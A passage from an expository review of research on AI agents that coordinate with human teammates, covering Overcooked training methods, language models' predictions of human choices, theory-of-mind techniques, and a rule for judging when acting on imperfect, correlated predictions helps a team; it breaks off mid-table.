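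The imitation network acted more randomly than a self-trained agent, so practising with it exposed the agent to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether this variety, rather than the network's resemblance to people, explained the result. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent in many different kitchens to see whether variety could replace human data.

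### More partners and more kitchens

Later results make this explanation more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a population of partners that had each learned by playing with themselves, along with less skilled versions of those partners saved earlier in training. This method, *fictitious co-play*, uses no human data. When paired with people, the agent scored significantly higher than one trained with a model of human play, and people strongly preferred it.

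People differ in their preferences as well as their skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored what the person was doing and added onions, which made the soup worthless. A goal-based model that allowed for a preference for tomatoes could have inferred that preference from the person's first few moves. Designers who train agents with artificial partners have to include some that prefer tomatoes. *PopGen* (2026) describes partners written as computer code, and trains the agent more often with those it performs poorly with.

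*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. The agent practised only with itself, but in kitchens generated at random from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possibilities, so it couldn't rely on a habit such as always using the top pot. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it the best teammate of all the agents.

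In November 2026, Patrick Zhang, Yancheng Liang and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six partners in random kitchens and kept an early, a middle and a late version of each. They then trained the final agent with these partners, also in random kitchens.

Seventy-three people recruited online each played one short game with each of six agents, in random order, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than each of the other five. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Four of the other agents had trained in the test kitchens, while the new agent had not encountered them before.

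Its training partners scored 0.30 on average across five kitchens, on a measure of variety that is zero if all the partners act alike. The partners used to train three of the other agents scored 0.31, 0.34 and 0.43, so the most varied partners did not produce the best teammate. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, that partners in Overcooked that helped an agent learn an implicit theory of mind were more useful than partners that merely behaved in many different ways.

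### Predictions inside a trained policy

Patrick Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their agent had learned to predict its partners. During training they added a penalty for wrong forecasts of what the kitchen would look like one step later:

objective = team reward − λ × forecast error

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The next state of the kitchen depends partly on what the partner does, so a good forecast has to take the partner's move into account. Without this penalty, agents did clearly worse with unfamiliar AI partners. The researchers didn't test such an agent with people, so the human results can't tell us how much of the benefit came from forecasting and how much from the mix of partners and kitchens.

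The forecasts show which way the agent expected its partner to move. They were right more often than chance with both human and AI partners, and were more accurate in games where the team scored well. Patrick Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. Teams may also have done better because the agent predicted its partner correctly.

The agent's internal state also contained information about its partner's skill. From this state, a simple classifier could tell whether an AI partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier became more accurate during the game. The researchers found no such information in the agent trained only with itself. In games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched the players' self-reported experience with Overcooked.

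The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion while one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to the partner. With an unskilled partner, it tended to fill the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

This kind of model of a teammate is useful but crude. It captures general skill better than what a particular partner intends to do next. At the junction, a robot using it might infer that the rescuer is experienced, but not why she turned left.

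Agents can learn to adapt to their partners without a training penalty for wrong predictions about them. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), agents with memory that trained with partners of varied competence made 9.43 soups per game with unfamiliar AI partners, compared with 5.8 for agents with memory that trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

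It may still help to make the inference explicit. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, start with a set of agents that trained in pairs, and group these pairs by how well they can swap partners:

similarity = (total score after swapping) / (total score with original partners)

If two pairs score 100 each with their original partners and 50 each after swapping, their similarity is 0.5. Ni and colleagues train a specialist to work with each group. During a game, neural networks estimate what the partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the group that fits best.

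This method did at least as well as a single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. But it was tested only with AI partners, and predicting intentions added little, since a version that predicted basic actions such as moving left, instead of 44 possible intentions, did nearly as well.

### Removing partner prediction

Beiwen Zhang, Yongheng Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested more directly whether predicting a human partner helps. Before the game, a language model wrote the agent's strategy as two sets of if-then rules, one to predict the partner's next task and one to choose the agent's own. For example, if the partner has just picked up an onion, the rules predict that the partner will put it in a pot. The agent then follows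 the rules without consulting the language model again.

The researchers compared this agent with two simpler versions. Twenty volunteers, nearly all new to Overcooked, took part in tests covering five kitchens. The last column averages the published results with AI partners over the five kitchens and both player positions.

| Version | Score with people | Points with AI partners |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the partner and acts on the prediction | Highest in all five kitchens | 154 |
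| Has prediction rules, but its action rules don't use them | Second | 155 |
| Has no prediction rules | Lowest | 145 |

Most of the differences were statistically significant when the partners were people. With AI partners, having prediction rules raised the score by about ten points, half the value of a soup, and acting on the predictions during the game added nothing on average. Beiwen Zhang and colleagues suggest that some AI partners are hard to predict.

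These prediction rules predict a single task from what the partner is holding and has just done. They don't represent false beliefs, planning depth or personal preferences. They still helped agents work with people, at least in a game where someone holding an onion has few sensible things to do with it. Rules this simple would probably help the robot much less, because the rescuer's left turn had five ordinary explanations.

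### Inferring only what a partner can do

If someone never carries the plates, they may prefer other work, or they may be unable to lift them. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to infer only what a partner is able to do. They describe the partner with a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to chop vegetables. After each task, the AI agent does the following:

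1. It samples 500 possible lists of capabilities.
2. For each list, it works out how the team would have done the task if the partner had those capabilities.
3. It keeps the lists whose predicted course of events is close to what happened.
4. It assumes the partner has a capability if more than half of the lists it has kept so far include it.

The agent can reuse the result in a different task with the same partner, an advantage over a policy trained for one kitchen. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the method made almost no errors after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that its partner had to correct fell from about 75% to under 30% with a fairly capable partner, and to under 5% with a much less capable one.

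People were harder to model. Fifteen participants each played 15 games in a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities. The game blocked some of their actions, so the researchers knew each player's true capabilities. The original method often learned nothing, because people rarely followed the one plan it expected for each list of capabilities. An extended version compares what happened with up to 50 plans for each list. For three types of restricted player, this reduced the share of capabilities it got wrong from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39%, and from 46% to 27%.

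These are large improvements, but the final error rates are still poor. One type of player could not handle three ingredients, and another could not handle two plates or deliver dishes. Each type lacked three of the ten capabilities, so a robot that assumed these players could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of the capabilities. The extended method was wrong about 29% and 27%, barely better than making no inference.

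Even a correct list of capabilities may not predict what someone will do. In the simulated version of Overcooked, Tisnikar and colleagues found that the robot gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but for two of the three types of partner it needed correcting about as often as before. There were several good ways to make each dish, and the partner's capabilities did not determine which one they would choose. Such a list can still help the robot divide the work. If the rescuer can't move the rubble, the robot has to do it, whichever casualty she wants to treat first.

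### Bounded rationality with unfamiliar teammates

*Ad hoc teamwork* means working with new teammates without agreeing on a strategy in advance. *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) combined a goal-based model with learning from data in this setting, using recordings of 45 people who each played 16 games. In the games, the person walked to one of several workstations, and an AI agent had to work out which one so that it could bring the right tool.

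The model uses noisy rationality, but with a separate reliability for each location s on the map. To estimate it, the researchers first calculate

R(s) = optimal moves from s / all moves from s

A move is optimal if it keeps the person on a shortest route to the goal. People visited 399 of the 870 locations. They nearly always moved optimally at about 60% of these, and did so between half and nine tenths of the time at about another 30%. They almost never moved optimally at the remaining 10%, but most of those were locations that a single person had visited once.

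The separate reliabilities let the model account for some decisions being harder than others, but they apply only to the maps in the data. The model also assumes that people move at random in any location that nobody visited in the data, so the agent would learn nothing about a person's goal from their moves there, even if they walked straight towards one workstation.

The formula that converts R into reliability is also approximate. Someone who picks the better of two possible moves half the time is no more reliable than a coin toss, so the reliability should be zero, but the formula gives a positive value. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and had not yet built an agent that used the model.

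Designers can also give human limits to the artificial partners an agent trains with. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) did this in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, using a spacecraft-landing game where one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They created 45 partners that react with a typical delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds, pause before the next action, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner then learned to land as well as it could within its own limits, which is close to the definition of bounded rationality.

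In preliminary results, these partners played more like people than unrestricted agents did. Agents trained with them did as well with unfamiliar AI partners as the best agents trained by other methods, and were the only agents whose performance did not depend on how their training partners had been created. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with people but have not reported its results.

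The limits in this study are on perception and reaction time, which matter a great deal when landing a spacecraft. A simulated rescuer with slow reactions and poor eyesight could still plan far enough ahead to avoid the locked stairwell. To prepare a robot for the rescuer who doesn't plan that far ahead, its designers would also need to limit how far ahead its training partners plan.

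## Language models as predictors of human teammates

A large language model has learned about what people want, believe and do from a large amount of text, so a designer can use one to predict the rescuer without recording her missions or listing her possible goals. The robot's software describes in words where the casualties are, what she has heard over the radio, and that she has just turned left. It then prompts the model to infer where she thinks the bleeding casualty is, what she is trying to do, or where she will go next.

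The wording of the question affects the model's answer. A designer can request a prediction with "What will she do?" or have the model play the teammate's part with "What would you do in her place?", in which case the answer depends on how the model itself chooses. The designer can also have the model reason step by step before it answers, or *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on records of human choices.

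A correct answer about the rescuer's mind is only useful if the robot acts well on it. In the framework of *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant first infers the user's mental state from the conversation, then chooses a reply that suits that state and the task. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models cover only the inference. The model reads a story and is asked, for instance, where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out of the room. A model could answer every such question correctly and still interrupt the rescuer to tell her something she already knows.

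### Predicting which gamble people choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested predictions of choices between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. The human data covered 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The researchers asked five models what a participant would choose, then compared the answers with what people chose and with *expected value*, the amount a gamble pays on average. These are the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement:

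| Model | With people, immediate answer | With people, after reasoning | With expected value, immediate answer | With expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. Reasoning brought the models' predictions slightly closer to people's choices and much closer to expected value. The published figures imply that most people chose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of problems, whereas GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted that they would do so in about 97%.

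A robot that made this mistake would infer too much from the rescuer's actions. Suppose she takes the better of two routes to her goal 74% of the time. Seeing her turn toward a goal should then multiply the odds that it is hers by about 3, but a robot that assumed she chose the better route 97% of the time would multiply them by about 32.

The models' predictions were also too certain. After reasoning, each model gave one definite answer per problem, although people were often divided. The published correlations and errors suggest that a forecast of 50% for every problem would have had a squared error of roughly 0.05, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and report similar results. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its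 predictions about people were.

Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality, though. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $5 to a 50% chance of $11 may have worked out the averages correctly but dislike risk. The test therefore doesn't measure whether language models overestimate how far people plan ahead or how much they remember.

In a second task, the language models had to infer preferences from choices. If someone takes one red sweet when they could have had both a blue and a green one, they probably like red a lot. The models compared 47 such choices and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item. GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and people's ranking correlated at 0.98 with models of rational choice. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

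So people also expect others to be more rational than they really are, as Baker and colleagues had suspected. This helps explain how a language model can seem to understand people while predicting them badly. If human judges rate its explanation of the left turn as convincing, the reason may be that they also overestimate how rational people are.

### Playing the person's part

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to choose as if they were participants. This didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o's choices after reasoning correlated with expected value at 0.90.

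*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people. In one task, players repeatedly drew from four decks of cards and had to discover that the decks with the largest immediate rewards lost money in the long run. All five models did better than people, and most learned faster. The models varied their choices less than people did, sticking more consistently to whatever had worked best.

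In another task, players bet on which colour of box hid a coin. People bet more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds, and Gemini usually bet under 30% and scored worse than people. "Near-optimal" therefore overstates some of these results, but no model here, whether it played well or badly, would be a realistic stand-in for a rescuer who is still learning which rooms are worth searching.

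Nobody seems to have repeated Liu and colleagues' prediction task with 2026 models. Most studies of newer models look at what the models themselves choose. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* offered them a gamble or a certain amount:

| Model | Took the gamble when it was worth more | Took the gamble when it was worth less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
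| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% |

The newer models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) follow expected value much more closely than GPT-4o mini. These figures don't show how well the models would predict people's choices, because a model that always takes the gamble with the higher expected value might still correctly predict that people won't always do so.

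How closely language models resemble people varies by task and by model, with no single trend towards rationality. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) examined what best predicted players' next unsafe choice in a game about a race to develop AI. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose predictors ranked in the same order of importance as people's, with the opponent's last move first.

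A language model may reach human-like choices in a different way than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. Like people, every model chose premium more often when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat instead of a routine one. According to the theory under test, people choose premium more often for a treat because it makes them care more about quality and less about price.

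The researchers checked this by varying price and quality slightly. Among the ten models whose outputs allowed the test, only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both changes. The comparison with humans relies on a theory and earlier experiments, not on people who answered the same questions. Still, a model that matches people's choices at one set of prices may not match them at another.

### Reasoning that stays at one level

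A language model that stands in for several rescuers should also reproduce the differences between them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one of the games, players guess a number, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. People's guesses averaged 36.7 and spread over several levels of reasoning, while each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. Making the models answer more randomly only widened these clusters.

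The largest model guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. This guess is below level 1 on Teo's scale, which starts from a random player's average of 50. But 44.4 is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from the top of the range. An observer needs to know where a player's reasoning started to infer its depth from a single guess.

Teo concludes that larger models reason more deeply. But in this game, two of the six model sizes didn't fit that pattern, and chance alone would put the other four in the right order one time in 24.

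In the other test, four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did best by keeping everything. When Teo gave the largest model the other players' average contribution, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each one-token increase in that average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

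Over a whole game, the model behaved less like people. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, but the model's rose by about 0.15. It nearly always contributed its usual amount, even when the instructions made clear that it was the last round. Teo attributes this to the model recalling a level of reasoning associated with this type of game and not revising it as the game goes on. Another possible cause is that each group consisted of copies of one model, so there was no selfish player for the others to react to.

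These results may not apply to larger models. Teo cites other work in which frontier models do stop contributing in the last round and guess about 18 in the number game. A guess of 18 is the best reply to an average of 27, which suggests those models expected the other players to reason further than people usually do. A robot with the same expectation might leave the near room for a rescuer who expects the robot to take it, so neither would go there.

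### Training on ten million human choices

If ordinary language models expect too much of people, they can be trained on what people actually do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next response from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far. Training added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number and left the original ones unchanged.

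The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table converts the models' scores into the probability that each model typically gave to what the person did.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
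| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur predicted new people better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared. It could also generate realistic behaviour by itself. In a task where some people plan and others repeat whatever was last rewarded, its simulated participants showed the same mixture, unlike Teo's copies of a single model.

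In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. They changed the text it was given for the four tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four when it had no instructions, and when the instructions told it always to answer "J". When it could see only the participant's earlier key presses, it beat them on two. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text, so it made some use of that information, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies heavily on statistical patterns in the answers.

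Part of this criticism seems too strong. Without the instructions, Centaur's input still showed how many points each choice had earned, which reveals much of the task. People may also have habits, such as repeating their last choice, that a good predictor should use. Centaur's failure with the misleading instruction is more serious. Someone told always to press J would do so, yet Centaur kept predicting what people had done under different instructions. If a commander ordered the rescuer to search the left wing first, a robot with this weakness might still predict a right turn.

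Centaur does worse at reproducing human limits. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of a news story by Science (2025). Memory for digits was one of the tasks in Psych-101, and Centaur had predicted people's answers in it better than the psychologists' model did. It had evidently learned how people respond to lists of ordinary length, but not that they fail to recall much longer ones. A robot that relied on Centaur might read the rescuer a long list of room numbers and predict that she would remember them all.

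*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. A robot can predict well without such a mechanism, but it would have trouble working out whether its teammate forgot the message or never planned as far as the stairwell. Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not answered its questions before publication.

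### Feeling understood and doing better

Experiments with people show that an agent's inferences about a person's mind may make little difference to the result. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a version of Overcooked with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Each person worked with one version of the agent that inferred their intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its behaviour to suit, and another that did not. The researchers also divided the participants into four groups, whose communication with the agent ranged from no messages to messages in both directions.

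Giving the agent theory of mind made no significant difference to the team's performance, but it helped people understand the agent and feel that the agent understood them. They judged the agent's understanding mainly by whether it coordinated its actions with theirs, not by what it wrote. Teams with two-way messaging performed worse than the others, and most participants found messages a burden during the real-time task. The messaging result is less certain than the comparison between agents, because the messaging groups averaged only 17 people each, while every participant worked with the agent both with and without theory of mind.

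Gong and colleagues asked whether models that do better on theory-of-mind tests also become better assistants. They used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried four ways of improving them:

- a prompt to imagine what might happen next and reflect on it;
- a prompt to consider only what the other person knows;
- fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about minds;
- reinforcement learning on such examples, for Llama only.

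These methods raised scores on existing story-based tests. The researchers then used the models in conversations with simulated users who needed help with maths, physics, moral questions, programming or editing, but no method produced a statistically significant improvement there. On the question-answering tasks, the best version of GPT-4o scored 83.4%, compared with 83.2% for the original. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's physics score from 74.8% to 68.2%.

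In conversations about emotional problems, the methods did help GPT-4o. The better of the two prompts raised its overall score from about 7.4 to between 7.5 and 7.6 in both sets of conversations, and its empathy and listening improved. Llama's results were mixed, and both kinds of further training lowered its scores for ethical conduct.

One hundred people then talked to the models about problems such as a job crisis and ranked their replies. With four versions of GPT-4o, random rankings would give each an average rank of 2.5. The original averaged 2.53 and the best version 2.43. Neither this difference nor those between the Llama versions were statistically significant. The paper concludes that theory-of-mind methods improve the user's experience, although its participants showed little preference between the versions.

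The methods may have failed because they teach a model to answer questions about characters in a story. Someone who asks for help with physics has usually said what they want, and the harder part is getting the physics right. At the junction, the rescuer has explained nothing, so a correct inference could help much more, but none of the tests resembles that situation. The tests also used small or older models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

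### Learning to anticipate a reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, train a model to predict its user and to use the prediction in the same conversation. At each turn, their assistant can ask a question, submit its last draft as the final answer, or write a new draft. If it writes a draft, it does the following before the user sees anything:

1. It predicts how the user would reply to the draft.
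2. If the predicted reply is dissatisfied, it revises the draft and predicts again.
3. It shows the draft once it expects the user to be satisfied, or when it reaches a limit on revisions.

During training, a simulated user supplies the true reply to every draft, including those it would never normally see. The assistant learns to predict these replies and also learns by reinforcement from

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

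where both quantities run from 0 to 1, and effort reflects the number of turns and the length of the messages. Accurate predictions earn no reward of their own. The researchers also limit how strongly the prediction training can influence each update, so that the task remains the priority.

The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, solved 79.6% of the maths problems, compared with 74.1% for a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also beat the other methods at programming and writing. With the same reward, adding the prediction training reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in programming and 17% in writing, and raised scores. This comparison is better evidence for the value of prediction than a higher score on a story test, because it changes only the prediction training and measures performance on the task itself.

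An assistant can't learn what only the user knows by predicting the user's reply. If the robot drafts "Turn back, the casualty is on the right", it may predict the answer "I know, I'm fetching a dressing" and keep quiet, but it may just as easily predict "Thank you" and be wrong. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues let the assistant ask questions, but rewarding it for asking more of them lowered its scores in all three kinds of task.

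Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the assistant, simulated all the users in these experiments. The assistant may therefore have learned to anticipate another language model, including mistakes the two models share. The simulated users also had reference information about the task and time to answer every question, while a busy rescuer might not answer.

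## When better predictions make a better team

After predicting what the rescuer will do, an AI agent has to choose its own action. It works out how good each option would be under each explanation of her behaviour, weights these values by the probabilities of the explanations, and picks the option with the highest total. One option is always to act as it would have without the prediction, so the prediction is useful only if it leads the agent to a better action.

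Predicting people accurately does not guarantee a better team. In Seow and colleagues' rescue game, a model that matched up to 65% of people's choices did not measurably change the score, and in Swamy and colleagues' driving task, a false prediction led to a better merge.

Suppose two robots each take part in 100 rescues, and every correct prediction gains the team one point compared with having no prediction. The first robot is right 90 times, but each of its ten mistakes puts it in the rescuer's way and loses 12 points, so its team ends up 30 points worse off than with no predictions. The second is right only 80 times, but its mistakes lose nothing, so its team ends up 80 points better off.

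### The break-even accuracy

Beaumaster and Schrater derive the accuracy an agent needs before it should act on a belief. Let acting on a correct belief gain one unit, and let acting on a wrong one lose L units. If the agent is right with probability a, then

expected gain = a − (1 − a) × L

which is zero when

a = L / (1 + L)

This gives a threshold of 50% when L is 1 and 75% when L is 3, as in the earlier junction example, and 90% when L is 9. A robot whose false alarms send the rescuer out of the building may well need to be right 90% of the time.

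Gains and losses are both relative to what the team would achieve if the agent ignored its beliefs about its teammate. A rescuer who copes well alone has more to lose from a bad intervention. If she is stuck without help, a wrong guess may do no harm, and then the agent should act however unsure it is.

Beaumaster and Schrater tested the rule in three simulated games, in which they could set both the accuracy of an AI coordinator's beliefs and the cost of its mistakes:

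- *Task assignment.* Twelve workers each follow one of ten hidden rules. Left alone, they choose reasonable tasks but not the best ones. The coordinator assigns one worker per round. A badly wrong assignment wastes the round at the mildest setting, and removes the worker for several rounds at the harshest.
- *Foraging.* Six agents with hidden skill levels collect food on a grid. The coordinator groups them according to the levels it thinks they have, and a group that is too weak for its item pays a penalty.
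- *Hanabi.* In this cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or number. Here each of the four players follows one of two hidden conventions. Under one, a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep these". The other reverses them. A hint in the wrong convention can make a teammate play the wrong card, which costs a life, and a team with no lives left scores zero.

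| Game | Break-even accuracy, mildest setting | Break-even accuracy, harshest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | 66% | 78% |
| Foraging | 32% | 64% |
| Hanabi | 62% (five lives) | 85% (one life) |

The threshold rose with the harm a mistake caused in all three games. In task assignment, the formula fitted the results almost perfectly, with L rising from about 1.9 to 3.5. When the researchers kept workers idle until someone assigned them a task, the threshold disappeared, because a wrong assignment no longer disrupted any work.

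Some mistakes never lead to the damaging event, so they do no more harm when that event is made worse. If the coordinator confuses two rules that suit the same type of task, nobody gets removed, and the break-even accuracy for such errors was 26% at every setting. In foraging, a coordinator that underestimates its agents forms groups that are too large. This wastes helpers but never triggers the penalty, so the threshold for underestimates stayed at 70%. Overestimates became the more dangerous error only once the penalty was above about 1.3. A single accuracy figure for a human model doesn't show these differences.

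### Mistakes that happen together

An agent usually acts on several beliefs at once, and one piece of misleading evidence can make more than one of them wrong. Whether that is good or bad depends on the task.

Suppose a robot has to time a lift so that two rescuers reach a trapped casualty together. It predicts each rescuer's destination correctly 80% of the time, and the lift fails if either prediction is wrong. If the errors are independent, the lift fails 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time. If the two predictions are always both right or both wrong, the lift fails only 20% of the time.

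Suppose two robots watch one rescuer approach the locked stairwell, and a warning from either is enough. Each reads her correctly 80% of the time. She gets no warning only if both misread her. That happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

| What loses the task | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
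| Either error | 36% | 20% |
| Only both errors together | 4% | 20% |

Every belief in this table is 80% accurate. What differs is the chance that both are wrong. In the lift example,

chance of failure = 0.2 + 0.2 − chance that both are wrong

and in the stairwell example the chance of failure is simply the chance that both are wrong. Accuracy fixes the two 0.2s but allows the remaining term to be anything from 0 to 20%.

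Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this. If the harm from one wrong belief depends on which other beliefs are wrong, and acting on wrong beliefs can hurt the team, then any decision rule based only on accuracy will be wrong about some models.

In a study of the game Hanabi, the researchers scored teams on a scale where 0 is the result of a cautious team, which gives only hints that are safe under both conventions, and 1 is the result of a team that knows every convention. The cautious team made 11 to 13 points out of 25, and the informed team made 18 to 20. With five lives and beliefs that were 70% accurate, a team whose members made independent errors scored 0.26. When all the observers of a player shared the same belief about that player, the score fell to −0.09, which is worse than staying cautious.

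The reason is the same as in the stairwell example. If one observer misreads a player's convention, another can still give the hint that saves an important card, unless everyone misreads the convention in the same way. With two or more lives, teams whose members made the same errors lost 28% to 36% more of these cards.

### Accurate models with the same blind spots

Beaumaster and Schrater then replaced the artificial errors with those of five language models. Each model read the public record of the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games and inferred every player's convention. It did this four times per game, so the researchers could form teams of observers from copies of one model. The table covers only players who received a hint in those rounds, since the record contained no evidence about the others.

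| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer misreads the player | 32% | 11% |
| All three observers misread the player | 16% | 9% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Number of independent observers the three are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row is ln(chance that all three are wrong) / ln(chance that one is wrong), which would be 3 if the observers were independent. Opus 5.5 makes about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies usually make them together. When one copy misread a player, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Putting three copies of Opus 5.5 in a team to catch each other's errors would therefore give hardly any protection.

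At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens but was no more accurate about these players. A team of different Claude models did a little better. Its members were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5, but all three misread the same player only 7.5% of the time. Most of the overlap in errors remained, because some players were hard for every model to read.

A designer who relied on the break-even accuracy for independent errors would therefore have approved some harmful teams. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 exceeded that accuracy in games with two lives, yet scored worse than the cautious team. The same happened with four other language-model teams, although two of them exceeded it so narrowly that they are weak evidence.

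In task assignment, the rule failed in the opposite direction. Sonnet 5.5 identified only half of the workers' rules correctly, which is below the threshold at every setting. It still gained 22% to 32% of what a perfectly informed coordinator would have gained, because only 1% of its errors were of the harmful kind. Seven small classifiers were 42% to 53% accurate, and acting on their predictions also helped in 33 of the 35 combinations of classifier and harm that the researchers tried, although the accuracy rule would have ruled out all 35.

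### Testing a deployment before it happens

Beaumaster and Schrater propose judging each *deployment*, meaning a particular model used in a particular task with particular costs. Their test, the *Blind-Spot Gate*, works as follows:

1. Simulate the task with a coordinator whose beliefs are all correct, and measure the benefit b₀ over a team that ignores its beliefs.
2. Repeat the simulation with one belief u made wrong. The change in the benefit is c_u.
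3. Repeat it with two beliefs u and v made wrong. I_uv is whatever change the two single errors don't account for. It is positive if their damage overlaps and negative if they make each other worse.
4. Collect the model's answers without acting on them. Record how often it gets each belief wrong (q_u) and how often it gets each pair wrong together (m_uv).
5. Add everything up, and use the model only if the total is positive:

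expected benefit = b₀ + Σ q_u c_u + Σ m_uv I_uv

At the stairwell, for example, an error by one robot does no harm because the other gives the warning, so harm occurs only when both robots err.

The researchers compared ways of deciding on 57 language-model deployments. They made each decision using half of the recorded episodes and scored it on the other half. They repeated this for 20 random splits. "Clearly" in the table means the 95% interval excluded zero. The last column shows the average benefit lost through wrong decisions, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

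| Basis for the decision | Clearly harmful deployments approved, per split | Clearly useful ones rejected, per split | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
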